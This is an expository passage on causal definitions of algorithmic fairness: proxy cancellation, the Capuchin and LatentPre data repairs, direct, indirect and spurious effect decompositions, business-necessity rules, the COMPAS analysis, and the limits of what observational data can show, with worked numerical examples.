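The procedure for proxies is similar but does not need the sensitive attribute as an input. Suppose that interviewers react to a hobby H listed on the CV, so that

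X = αA + βH + N,

and the model's score is λ₁H + λ₂X. When we set H to a value h, the score becomes (λ₁ + λ₂β)h + λ₂(αA + N). It stops depending on h when λ₁ = −λ₂β, which gives

R = λ₂(X − βH).

If a hobby adds two points to the interview rating, the model subtracts those two points. The remaining influence of sex on the rating stays in the score, because the benevolent default permits it.

An employer might instead delete the hobby from the model's inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that this is enough if no directed path runs from the proxy to any other input. Here a path runs from the hobby to the rating, because the interviewers saw the hobby and their reaction to it affected the rating. Without the hobby as an input, the model cannot subtract the two points.

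β is difficult to find because sex is a confounder: it influences both the hobby and the rating. If an analyst regresses the rating on the hobby alone, the slope includes part of the influence of sex. The three-equation example near the start has the same structure, with a true effect of 1 and an observed slope of 1.5. With those numbers, the analyst would subtract 1.5 points per unit of H instead of 1, turning an advantage for people with the hobby into a penalty of half a point per unit. If sex is the only confounder, an analyst who has recorded it can get the right β by including it in the regression. So the sensitive attribute is useful here too, though only while building the model.

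Both procedures work neatly because the equations are linear. In his thesis, Kilbertus explains that if a proxy multiplies the rest of the formula by a non-zero factor, one can also cancel it by dividing by that factor. If the proxy enters through something like sin(e^(X·H)), there may be no sensible way to separate it out. The 2017 paper gives derivations and proofs but no experiments, and its methods require the analyst to already have a correct causal graph.

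### Repairing data with admissible variables

Few analysts have such a graph, let alone the equations that go with it. Salimi and colleagues designed their system, Capuchin, to work without either. The user only has to divide the attributes other than the sensitive one into *admissible* variables, through which the sensitive attribute is allowed to influence the outcome, and inadmissible ones. Admissible variables are the same as resolving variables, and Capuchin treats an attribute as inadmissible unless the user lists it as admissible.

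They call a predictor *justifiably fair* if

P(R = r | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(R = r | do(A = b), do(K = k))

for every r and k, and for every set of variables K that includes all the admissible ones. In other words, once we fix the admissible variables by intervention, along with any others we like, changing the sensitive attribute must make no difference to the distribution of predictions. A predictor satisfies this if every directed path from the attribute to the prediction passes through an admissible variable. Makhlouf and colleagues note that justifiable fairness therefore typically coincides with the absence of unresolved discrimination.

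Two invented colleges show how it differs from statistical criteria. Each has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and department is the admissible variable.

| | Dept. A, men | Dept. A, women | Dept. B, men | Dept. B, women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College I, admitted | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| College II, admitted | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

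College I selects applicants by their hobbies, which depend on sex. Department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and department B does the opposite. The overall admission rates are equal, so the college satisfies demographic parity. It also passes the test for proxy discrimination if hobby coincides exactly with sex, because the test uses only the overall distribution, in which the two departments' biases cancel. Conditional statistical parity and justifiable fairness both detect the problem.

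College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. But women have a lower admission rate than men in both departments, so the college violates conditional statistical parity. This happens because applicants' choice of department depends on their qualifications as well as their sex. All ten men who applied to department A were qualified, compared with 40 of the 50 women. If a lottery had assigned the departments, each would have admitted half its men and half its women, which is why the college counts as justifiably fair. A comparison within categories can therefore indicate discrimination where there is none, even when the category is a valid resolving variable.

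Testing the definition directly would take a causal graph, so Capuchin instead requires that, among people with the same admissible attributes, the label be independent of the sensitive attribute and of every inadmissible one, which one can check in the data. Salimi and colleagues proved that any classifier that closely reproduces data of this kind is justifiably fair. The converse is false, since College II is fair but fails the condition when the user lists only department as admissible. Capuchin would then alter records that needed no repair. The user can avoid this by listing qualifications too.

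Capuchin repairs the training data by adding and deleting records, with the goal of changing as few as possible. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. One version translates the problem into logical clauses for a general-purpose solver. A simpler version replaces the actual counts with the counts expected if the condition held. In department A of College I, which admitted 32 of its 100 applicants, the repaired data would show a 32% admission rate for both sexes.

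This simpler version uses the pooled rate in each category, so it is open to the redlining objection that Žliobaitė and colleagues had raised. The repaired data can satisfy the condition and still contain a wider gap than the admissible variables explain.

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult census data, with hours, occupation, age and education among the admissible variables and marital status as inadmissible. They distrusted marital status because the income figure in Adult is household income for married people, and the data include more married men than married women. They measured discrimination as the ratio between the two sexes' odds of a high-income prediction, among people with the same admissible attributes. A partial repair with the solver removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. The repairs reduced discrimination about as much as deleting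 sex and marital status did, with much higher accuracy. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, two older methods designed for demographic parity increased discrimination between people with the same admissible attributes, although in some cases the increase was not statistically significant.

### When admissible attributes are ambiguous or missing

Capuchin assumes that the user can sort every attribute and that the data contain the ones that matter. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, look at what happens when either assumption fails. Their example of an ambiguous attribute is a loan applicant's postal code. It correlates with race, but it can also contain information about risk that the applicant's current wealth does not, for instance if the only large factory in town is about to close. Their example of a missing attribute is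 a scholarship applicant's resilience, which predicts academic success but isn't recorded in the data. Test scores depend heavily on family background, so a cautious user would list them as inadmissible, but a high score from a student with few advantages may also be a sign of resilience.

A cautious user who rules out the postal code or the test score loses the useful part along with the rest. Zheng and colleagues' system, LatentPre, tries to recover it in four steps:

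1. Remove every arrow from the sensitive and inadmissible attributes to the label.
2. Add a hidden factor that influences the label and those inadmissible attributes that had pointed directly to it. The factor must be independent of the sensitive attributes.
3. Estimate the factor. Starting from random values, the program calculates how likely each state of the factor is for each record, uses these likelihoods to re-estimate the probabilities in the graph, and repeats until little changes.
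4. Generate a new data set from the fitted graph and discard the hidden factor.

Many hidden factors could fit the same data. To identify one, LatentPre splits the affected inadmissible attributes into two groups and removes the direct links between them, so that the two groups and the label provide three separate signals of the factor.

To simulate ambiguity, the researchers reclassified randomly chosen useful attributes as inadmissible, one in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in a larger census data set. LatentPre reduced discrimination by 80%, 46% and 77% respectively, while predictive performance fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2%. When they deleted attributes instead, discrimination fell by 75%, 50% and 83%, and predictive performance by 0.4%, 0.3% and 2.6%.

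The solver version of Capuchin also did badly in these tests. On Adult and COMPAS, every result was either less fair than the unprocessed data or less accurate than dropping the sensitive and inadmissible attributes. On the larger census dataset, the program had not finished after 24 hours. These results are hard to reconcile with the good ones Salimi and colleagues reported for Adult, though Zheng and colleagues had to adapt the method for their version of the task.

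Requiring the hidden factor to be independent of race or family background keeps the method fair but limits what it can recover. In a segregated region, local economic conditions will differ by race, and LatentPre can keep only the part of them that does not. If a bank is entitled to consider a factory closure, it loses some of that legitimate information whenever the closure hits one group harder. The estimation also does not tie the hidden factor to resilience or the local economy, since the factor is whatever best explains the remaining pattern in the data. The researchers chose at random which attributes to hide or reclassify, so their tests measure how much predictive performance comes back, not whether a person would accept the recovered factor as a fair reason for a decision.

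## Measuring the effect along each path, and how much of it a predictor may carry

"Resolving" and "proxy" are labels for variables, but people often object to only one of the paths through a variable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding on loans. The path race → loan is direct discrimination, and race → postal code → loan is redlining. The path race → income → loan is acceptable, because a lender may turn down people who earn too little. If postal code also affects income, since some neighbourhoods have few good jobs, we might object to every path through postal code but accept the rest of income's influence. The sceptical default cannot separate the two, because treating income as resolving makes race → postal code → income → loan acceptable, while treating it as non-resolving makes race → income → loan discriminatory.

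Labels also give only a yes-or-no answer. A bank whose use of postal codes lowers the approval rate for black applicants by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same answer as a bank whose use of them lowers it by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues, and they measure the size of the effect along each path instead.

### Changing the attribute on one path only

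To measure the effect along one path, we change the sensitive attribute for that path and leave it unchanged for the others. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let W stand for the mediators. W(0) is the value a person's mediators would take if A were 0. Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome if A were 1 but the mediators stayed at W(0). This is a *nested counterfactual*, because it contains another counterfactual, W(0). At Berkeley, it would be the decision on an applicant whom the committee treats as a man, but who applied to the department she would have chosen as a woman.

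The *natural direct effect* is the average change in the outcome when A changes and the mediators do not:

E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))].

The *natural indirect effect* is the average change when the mediators respond to A and nothing else does:

E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))].

E stands for the average over everyone. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) compares two explanations of a 14-point gap in admission rates, the size of the gap in Berkeley's six largest departments. In both explanations, half the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments.

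| Chance of admission | Y(0, W(0)) | Y(1, W(0)) | Y(1, W(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, plus 70 points for applying to science | 45% | 45% | 59% |
| 10%, plus 14 points for being a man | 10% | 24% | 24% |

Only the committee's view of the applicant's sex changes from the first column of percentages to the second. The choice of department also changes from the second to the third. If science departments are easier to enter, the direct effect is 0 and all 14 points are indirect, but if the committees favour men, all 14 points are direct. The overall gap is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

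The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of admission, except men who apply to science, who have a 60% chance. The average is then 10% for both Y(0, W(0)) and Y(0, W(1)), 35% for Y(1, W(0)) and 45% for Y(1, W(1)). The direct effect is 25 points and the indirect effect is 0, but the total is 35. The other 10 points arise because applying to science raises the chance of admission only for men. Measuring the indirect effect among people treated as men recovers these points. The usual convention measures it in reverse, by moving the mediators from W(1) back to W(0), which gives 35 − 45 = −10. The total is then 25 − (−10) = 35. The minus signs in the formulas below come from this convention.

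### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Part of a gap between groups may not be caused by the sensitive attribute. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) describes an invented company that hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers are hired less often, although religion does not influence the decision. Education is a confounder that produces the entire gap. The measures of discrimination in use at the time either found no effect or could not separate confounding from the other sources of a gap.

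Zhang and Bareinboim therefore split the gap into three parts. We can follow the split by starting from the women's average outcome and changing one thing at a time until we reach the men's:

1. Change A from 0 to 1 for these women, but keep their mediators as they were. The outcome changes by the direct effect.
2. Let their mediators respond to the change. The outcome now changes by the indirect effect.
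3. Replace the women with the actual men. A is now 1 on every path before and after the swap, so any remaining change comes from confounders. This is the spurious effect.

The three changes add up to the gap exactly, whatever the equations behind the data. In the published formula,

gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect,

because Zhang and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in reverse, from 1 to 0. A negative indirect or spurious effect therefore adds to the lead of group 1.

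Zhang and Bareinboim count the spurious part of a gap as a possible form of discrimination, with redlining as an example. In one of their simulations, a gap of 35 points consisted of 7 direct, 5 indirect and 23 spurious points, so a ban on direct discrimination alone would have left 28 points.

The split requires only a rough causal graph. The *standard fairness model* sorts the variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. A and Z each influence W and Y, and W influences Y. A and Z may correlate for unspecified historical reasons, but A does not influence Z. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that the arrows among the confounders, or among the mediators, do not change the three effects. An analyst who knows that prior convictions and the current charge are both mediators does not need to decide which influences the other.

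Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from race to postal code, which makes postal code a mediator, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim give it as an example of a confounder. Treating postal code as a confounder instead of a mediator moves the effect of redlining from the indirect to the spurious part.

If there are no unrecorded confounders, all three effects can be calculated from ordinary data. If there are no confounders at all, the calculation is a version of Kitagawa's decomposition. It uses the women's distribution and the men's rates as weights, where Kitagawa's uses averages of the two groups. At the two-programme university, this gives a direct effect of 10 points and an indirect effect of 12, the same as the unexplained and explained parts respectively. The causal graph justifies calling the 12 points an effect of sex through the choice of programme.

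In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Suppose

W = 2A + noise, Y = A + 3W.

Changing A from 0 to 1 while W stays fixed raises Y by 1, so the direct effect is 1. The same change raises W by 2, and each unit of W raises Y by 3, so the indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6. (In the reversed convention it would be −6.) The gap in Y between the groups is therefore 1 + 6 = 7. A confounder would add a third, spurious term. If group 1 averaged half a unit more of some Z, and each unit of Z added 1 to W and directly added 2 to Y, that term would be 0.5 × (2 + 1 × 3) = 2.5.

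Because all of these measures are averages, they can hide discrimination when effects in opposite directions cancel out. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives another example, in which a company favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. The two age groups are equally large, so the natural direct effect is zero. The direct effect is 3.6 points for female applicants, because most of them are in the younger group, and 20 points for younger applicants.

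### Requiring some paths to carry nothing

With more than one mediator, the indirect effect may include both acceptable and unacceptable paths. A *path-specific effect* is the change in the outcome when A changes along a chosen set of paths and stays the same along the rest. Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018) and Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) require the effect along discriminatory paths to be zero.

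In the bank's original graph, where postal code does not influence income, we can measure redlining by treating applicants as black when we work out where they live and as white when we work out everything else. Suppose 70% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in districts where the bank's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower at every income. Redlining then lowers the approval rate of black applicants by (0.7 − 0.2) × 20 = 10 percentage points.

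The effects along some paths cannot be determined from such data, however much of it we have. This happens in the graph where postal code also influences income, if the bank may respond to a low income whatever its cause but may not respond to the postal code itself. We would have to treat an applicant's postal code as a black person's when it influences the loan directly and as a white person's when it influences income. To do that, we would need to know where the same applicant would live in both cases, and we only ever see one. Zhang and colleagues call this the "kite pattern", after the shape of the graph, and calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect instead. The problem does not arise if the bank must ignore both routes through postal code, because postal code then needs only one value.

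*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, permits no directed path at all. A prediction must be the same for a person as it would have been had the person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from that change:

P(R(a) = r | A = a, X = x) = P(R(b) = r | A = a, X = x).

X is the person's other recorded attributes, and R(b) is the prediction if A had been b. In the earlier interview example, the corrected score was 3E + N, where E is education and N is everything else that affects the rating. If being a man adds one unit of education, this score violates counterfactual fairness, because a woman would have scored 3 points more as a man. The score 3(E − A) + N satisfies the criterion. An employer who considers education a legitimate reason for a difference would therefore find counterfactual fairness too strict.

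Plečko and Bareinboim argue that it is also too weak, because it restricts only the combined effect of the directed paths. In their example, women perform one unit better at work than men, and a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance:

W = −A + U, Y = A + W + V,

where W is performance, Y is salary, and U and V are background factors. A woman with U = 2 and V = 0 performs at 2 and earns 2. As a man, she would perform at 1 and still earn 2. Every person passes the test, even though the executive underpays women for their work. The criterion also ignores spurious effects, so the company that hired only educated people would pass.

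To test counterfactual fairness, an analyst needs the equations as well as the causal graph. Suppose U is symmetric around zero, and change the men's performance from −1 + U to −1 − U. The graph and the data stay the same, but a woman with U = 1 would now earn 2 units less as a man. Plečko and Bareinboim add that the original definition is ambiguous about whether the prediction must stay the same for each individual or only on average among people with the same record.

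Even a direct effect need not be zero. Zhang and Bareinboim consider affirmative action that directly favours the disadvantaged group to offset other disparities. They call such a policy "narrowly tailored", a phrase from American law, if the direct preference lies between zero and the disparity that remains along the other paths. In the linear example, that disparity is 6. A preference of 4 for group 0 would reduce the gap to 2, and a preference of 8 would open a gap of 2 in the other direction.

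### How much a permitted path may carry

A rule that sets forbidden effects to zero does not limit the size of permitted ones. In the linear example, suppose the path through W is permitted and the direct path is forbidden. A predictor R = 4.5W has no direct effect, but its indirect effect is 2 × 4.5 = 9, which is 1.5 times the effect in the real outcome. A predictor that ignores W has an indirect effect of 0. Both predictors satisfy the rule.

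In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) proposed a rule for this case: a forbidden path must carry no effect in the prediction, and a permitted path must carry the same effect in the prediction as in the outcome. The prediction's indirect effect must therefore be 6, and R = 3W meets the rule.

Ordinary model fitting may not produce that predictor, because W can stand in for a deleted A, as programme did for sex in the decision-tree test. With two equally large groups and noise of variance 1, a model fitted to W alone has a slope of 3.25 instead of 3, which raises the indirect effect to 6.5. A test for only a direct effect would miss this increase. As with the hobby, the analyst needs to include A in the regression to find the right slope, then leave its term out of the predictor.

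Plečko and Bareinboim call the set of permitted effects the *business-necessity set*, after the legal doctrine that lets an employer use a criterion that the job requires. Their algorithm checks a predictor against it:

1. Decide which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects belong to the set.
2. For each effect in the set, calculate its size in the outcome and in the prediction. The predictor fails if they differ.
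3. For each effect outside the set, calculate its size in the prediction. The predictor fails if it is not zero.
4. A predictor that passes every check satisfies the rule.

With real data, the analyst replaces exact equality with statistical tests. A small sample therefore makes the tests easier to pass, since even a large difference may not be statistically significant. The algorithm also extends to individual paths in a larger graph, but the number of paths can grow too quickly for this to be practical.

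The choice of set determines how much of the gap survives. For the linear example, where A and W are the only inputs:

| Permitted effects | Required direct effect | Required indirect effect | Gap in predictions | Predictor that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | the same prediction for everyone |
| Direct only | 1 | 0 | 1 | R = A |
| Indirect only | 0 | 6 | 6 | R = 3W |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 7 | R = A + 3W |

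An empty set leads to demographic parity and a full set to calibration. The link to calibration is less obvious. Suppose a woman and a man both score 10 on R = A + 3W. The man's W is 3, of which 2 units come from A. If he were a woman, his W would be 1 and his outcome would be 3, which is 7 lower. His other characteristics contribute 7 units less than hers, and the effect of A on his real outcome makes up exactly that difference. If the score included less than the full 7 units, men and women with the same score would have different average outcomes.

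Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that demographic parity and calibration are two ends of a spectrum, so an organisation does not have to choose one or the other. The two criteria are still incompatible when the groups' outcomes differ, but the dispute is then about which paths to permit.

The correspondence at the ends is looser than this suggests, because the algorithm compares only average effects. Adding random noise to R = A + 3W would leave every effect unchanged, so the predictor would still pass with the full set. But it would no longer be calibrated, because the outcomes of people with the same noisy score would tend toward their own group's average. The rule also uses the recorded outcome as its standard, so errors in the record pass into the permitted effects.

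### The COMPAS score

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the algorithm to the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. The sensitive attribute is race, with white defendants as group 0 and non-white defendants as group 1. Age and sex are the confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are the mediators. The outcome is whether the records show that the person reoffended within two years.

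In their scenario, a court permits only the spurious effect, so predictions may differ by race only to the extent that the groups differ in age and sex. (One passage of the paper lists the mediators as the permitted set, which contradicts the rest of the analysis.) The researchers also built their own predictor, using the program fairadapt to adjust the data and remove the direct and indirect effects. The table shows each effect in percentage points with its 95% interval.

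| Effect | Reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect | −5.1 ± 1.2 | −7.7 ± 1.5 | −0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious | −3.2 ± 1.5 | −3.8 ± 1.6 | −2.8 ± 1.2 |

The indirect and spurious effects use the reversed convention, so their negative values raise the figure for non-white defendants. Together, the three effects give a racial gap of about 8 points in reoffending and 17 in Northpointe's predictions. The two gaps differ most in the direct effect, which is close to zero for reoffending and 6 points for the predictions.

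Northpointe's predictions fail because their direct and indirect effects should both be zero and are not. The spurious effect passes, since −3.8 is not significantly different from −3.2. The adjusted predictor passes all three checks but is less well calibrated. If the court had also permitted the indirect effect, Northpointe's predictions would still have failed because of the direct effect.

In this analysis, a direct effect is any influence of race that bypasses the recorded mediators, including any through facts about the defendant that are missing from the data. The 6 points therefore do not prove that Northpointe used race in its formula.

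The researchers then built four predictors, allowed to carry neither effect, only the spurious effect, only the indirect effect, or both. As expected, the one allowed neither came closest to demographic parity and was the worst calibrated, while the one allowed both was the best calibrated and furthest from parity. Allowing the spurious effect made little difference. Accuracy improved along with calibration, so a court that forbids more paths gets less accurate predictions of the recorded outcome.

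A similar analysis used the 2018 American Community Survey, a US government survey, to predict which employees earned more than $42,000 a year. Real earnings showed a large direct effect in favour of men, and an ordinary predictor reproduced it. An adjusted predictor removed the effect but was again less well calibrated.

### When a decision threshold widens the gap

A predictor usually produces a score, but a court or an employer has to make a yes-or-no decision. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) show how much this step can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and has no other information about them. An accurate score gives every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women. The gap rises from 2 percentage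 points to 100, although the score was accurate and calibrated.

To track this change, the researchers define the *margin complement* as the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Of the 100-point gap, 2 points come from the score and 98 from the difference in margin complements. The direct, indirect and spurious effects can each be split in the same way.

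The effect along a permitted path can grow in this way too. Suppose 50% of female and 70% of male applicants have a doctorate, and the chance of being hired is 60% with a doctorate and 10% without one. The average score is 35% for women and 45% for men, so the indirect effect is 10 points. With a threshold of 50%, everyone with a doctorate is hired and nobody else is, which doubles the effect to 20 points.

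Thresholds can also shrink an effect. If men received an extra 5 points regardless of their degree, their scores would be 65% and 15%. The threshold would still accept only people with doctorates, so the 5-point direct effect on scores would not change any decisions.

Suppose an employer may use doctorates, and applying a threshold to the score widens the resulting gap from 10 points to 20. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two standards for a permitted path. Both require the effect along the path to be the same for the score as for the outcome. *Weak business necessity* also forbids the threshold from adding to that effect, so the employer may keep only the 10-point gap. *Strong business necessity* does not limit what the threshold adds, so the 20-point gap is acceptable. On a forbidden path, neither the score nor the threshold may contribute any effect.

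Meeting weak business necessity can make a score much less useful. In the doctorate example, the employer could meet it by hiring each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, which restores the 10-point gap. But the employer would then turn away 40% of the applicants with doctorates and accept 10% of those without.

Plecko and Bareinboim returned to the COMPAS data with a threshold of 50%, in a scenario where the court permits both the indirect and the spurious effects but forbids the direct effect. The threshold significantly changed all three. It increased the direct effect, which is a violation under either strong or weak business necessity. Its contributions to the indirect and spurious effects are violations only under weak business necessity, and the court in the scenario had not said which version applied.

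They also describe the score's indirect effect as lower than the outcome's and see no cause for concern. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figures, which are −7.7 for the score and −5.1 for the outcome. The score's effect is lower only as a signed number, and it contributes more to the racial gap. Their own rule also requires a permitted effect in the score to equal the effect in the outcome, so an effect that was too small would fail too.

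The same kind of amplification appeared in hospital records from Boston, where the task was to select the half of intensive-care patients at highest risk of dying in hospital or staying more than ten days. The direct effect of race lowered black patients' chance of selection for the most acute care. Part of that effect was already in the recorded outcomes, and the cut-off added to it, with a few patients contributing especially large amounts.

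## What data alone cannot show, and what has to be assumed

Every figure in the COMPAS analysis depends on a causal graph that the researchers drew themselves. The graph is needed because statistical tests on the records cannot, in general, detect unresolved discrimination, which is influence of the sensitive attribute along a path with no resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this for every criterion computed from the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of attribute, label, inputs and predictions occurs. Even if someone has already named the resolving variables, no such criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

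### Two causal stories behind the same data

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, constructed two scenarios that produce identical data but seem to deserve different verdicts. Kilbertus and colleagues turned these scenarios into causal models to prove the theorem.

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants are reliable payers (Y = 1) and which are not (Y = −1). Each belongs to one of two equally large groups, A = 1 or A = −1, and the lender has two more columns of data, X₁ and X₂. Both scenarios use the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(2) is 0.88.

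In the *wealth scenario*, X₁ is an applicant's wealth. The groups differ in wealth, and reliability depends on wealth alone:

- A is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- X₁ has a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A), and A − 1 otherwise.
- Y is 1 with probability σ(2X₁), and −1 otherwise.
- X₂ = X₁ − A.

In the *record scenario*, the groups differ in reliability itself. X₂ is a payment record, which reflects only how reliable the person is, and X₁ is that record with the group added to it:

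- A is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), and −1 otherwise.
- X₂ = Y + N, where N is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- X₁ = X₂ + A.

We can check that the two sets of equations give the same joint distribution by going through the variables in turn:

1. A is a fair coin toss in both.
2. In the record scenario, X₁ = A + Y + N. Since Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), the mean of X₁ is A + 1 with that probability and A − 1 otherwise, exactly as in the wealth scenario.
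3. In the wealth scenario, the probability that Y = 1 is σ(2X₁), whatever the group. In the record scenario, the odds that a member of group A is reliable are σ(2A)/σ(−2A) = e^(2A). A payment record of X₂ multiplies these odds by e^(2X₂), the ratio of two normal densities centred on 1 and −1. The result is e^(2A + 2X₂) = e^(2X₁), which again corresponds to a probability of σ(2X₁).
4. X₂ equals X₁ − A in both.

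The most accurate score is therefore X₁ in both scenarios, since the probability of reliability rises with X₁ and nothing else in the data improves the prediction. But the lender computes it differently in each. In the wealth scenario, the score is the applicant's wealth, so the only path from A to R is A → X₁ → R, which is acceptable if wealth is a resolving variable. In the record scenario, the lender computes the score by adding the applicant's group to the payment record, so an arrow runs directly from A to R with no resolving variable on it.

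Two applicants, one from each group, both have X₂ = 0.5. Their scores of 1.5 and −0.5 correspond to a 95% and a 27% chance of being reliable. In the wealth scenario, one applicant is richer than the other. In the record scenario, they have identical payment records, and the lender prefers one only because of group membership. Any criterion based only on the joint distribution classifies both scenarios the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

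The most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂. In the record scenario, a lender using X₂ stops profiling and looks only at payment records. In the wealth scenario, the lender subtracts a unit from the wealth of everyone in group 1 and adds a unit for everyone in the other group, which Hardt, Price and Srebro describe as "corrective discrimination". If we also count the label Y as resolving, the results for X₂ are the reverse of those for X₁. The score X₂ exhibits unresolved discrimination in the wealth scenario, where an arrow runs from A to X₂, but not in the record scenario, where the only path from A to X₂ passes through Y.

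The proof has a weak spot, because it relies on drawing A and X₂ as the inputs of the score in the record scenario. A model that took the precomputed sum X₁ as its input would produce the same numbers, and it would satisfy the definition if X₁ still counted as resolving. X₁ should not count as resolving there, because a payment record with group membership added to it does not justify a difference in scores between groups. An analyst who knew what X₁ measured would see this, but that knowledge does not come from the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro similarly concluded that neither satisfying nor violating their own criterion, equalized odds, proves whether a predictor is fair.

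### Faithfulness

The two scenarios produce the same data only because their numbers match exactly. In the wealth scenario, A and X₂ are independent among people with the same Y, even though an arrow runs from A to X₂. The record scenario has an arrow from A to Y, but A and Y are independent among people with the same X₁. If X₂ were X₁ − 0.9A in the wealth scenario, A and X₂ would be dependent among people with the same Y, and the data would no longer fit the record scenario.

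A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if every independence in it follows from the layout of the arrows, and none from influences that happen to cancel. Both scenarios violate this condition. If it held, and if the graph's missing connections showed up as independences, as is usually assumed, the data would narrow the possible graphs to a class that shares the same independences. The wealth and record graphs belong to different classes, so an analyst could then tell them apart.

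Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is likely enough to matter, because people who design predictors create it on purpose. For example, the model that corrected the interview score subtracted half a point from men to cancel the half point that the interviewers had added. Arrows ran from sex to the corrected score, but the two were independent among applicants with the same education. In a limited sample, a near-cancellation can also look like an exact one.

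Bhadane and colleagues give a small model in which sex affects every decision, yet men and women have the same outcome rates. In an admissions version, two departments toss a fair coin for each applicant. One admits men only on heads and women only on tails, and the other does the reverse. Men and women each have a 50% chance of admission in both departments, so comparing their rates reveals no difference. But with the same coin toss, each applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had been of the other sex.

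Even if we assume faithfulness, the data don't determine the direction of every arrow. If two variables correlate, we can't tell from the independences in the data which one influences the other, so we need other knowledge to decide. At Berkeley, for instance, applicants chose a department before the admission decision, so there can't be an arrow from the decision to the choice.

### Kruskal's objection in numbers

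The departmental comparison at Berkeley also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both the choice of department and admission. Kruskal objected that state of residence might influence both. Invented figures for two departments show how much this could distort the comparison. In this example, half the women and half the men are state residents, and both departments prefer residents.

| | Dept. A, women | Dept. A, men | Dept. B, women | Dept. B, men |
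|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of that sex who apply here | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Residents among these applicants | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Admission rate, residents | 68% | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Admission rate, non-residents | 28% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Admission rate, all | 64% | 64% | 24% | 24% |

Every woman's chance of admission is 12 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same residence status in the same department. An analyst without the residence data would miss this and clear both departments, because each admits men and women at the same rate. The rates are equal because the women in each department are more often residents than the men are, and the preference for residents offsets the penalty on women.

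Sex and residence are unrelated among the applicants as a whole, but they become related within a department because both influence who applies there. For example, few women apply to department A unless they are residents, so a woman who applies there is probably a resident. Comparing men and women within a department therefore means comparing groups with different proportions of residents.

If the committees had ignored sex and used the men's rates for everyone, department A would have admitted 76% of its women and department B 36%. The analyst would have found a 12-point bias in favour of women, although there was none. The small advantage for women that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found could therefore have come from fair committees or from committees biased in either direction.

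Had the university recorded residence, the analyst could have compared applicants within each combination of department and residence and found the 12 points. In general, analysts can adjust for a confounder that has been recorded. In an invented example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a system that decides which teachers to fire may be biased against those whose pupils start the year at a low level. It fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes start at a low or a high level. But school location influences both the pupils' level and the firing decision. Adjusted for location, the firing rate would be 13% if every teacher had a low-level class and 4.4% if every teacher had a high-level one.

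Such an effect is *identifiable*, which means that every causal model with the same graph and the same observed data gives it the same value. With a hidden confounder between department and admission, the direct effect of sex is not identifiable, but Bhadane and colleagues showed that the data can sometimes show that one exists. Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission. If everyone applied to a given department, it would then accept the same fraction of all men as of all women. The men who actually applied and got in are part of that fraction, and the women who applied and were rejected are part of the remainder. So the share of all men who applied and got in, plus the share of all women who applied and were rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same holds with the sexes reversed. If any department exceeds this limit, sex must have had a direct effect. They also proved that if no department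 exceeds it, some model without a direct effect fits the data perfectly.

Berkeley's six largest departments stay well within the limit, but they would have done so whatever the committees decided, even if every department had accepted all of its male applicants and none of its female ones. Together, the two shares can never exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did, and that sum is largest for department C, at 12% + 32% = 44%.

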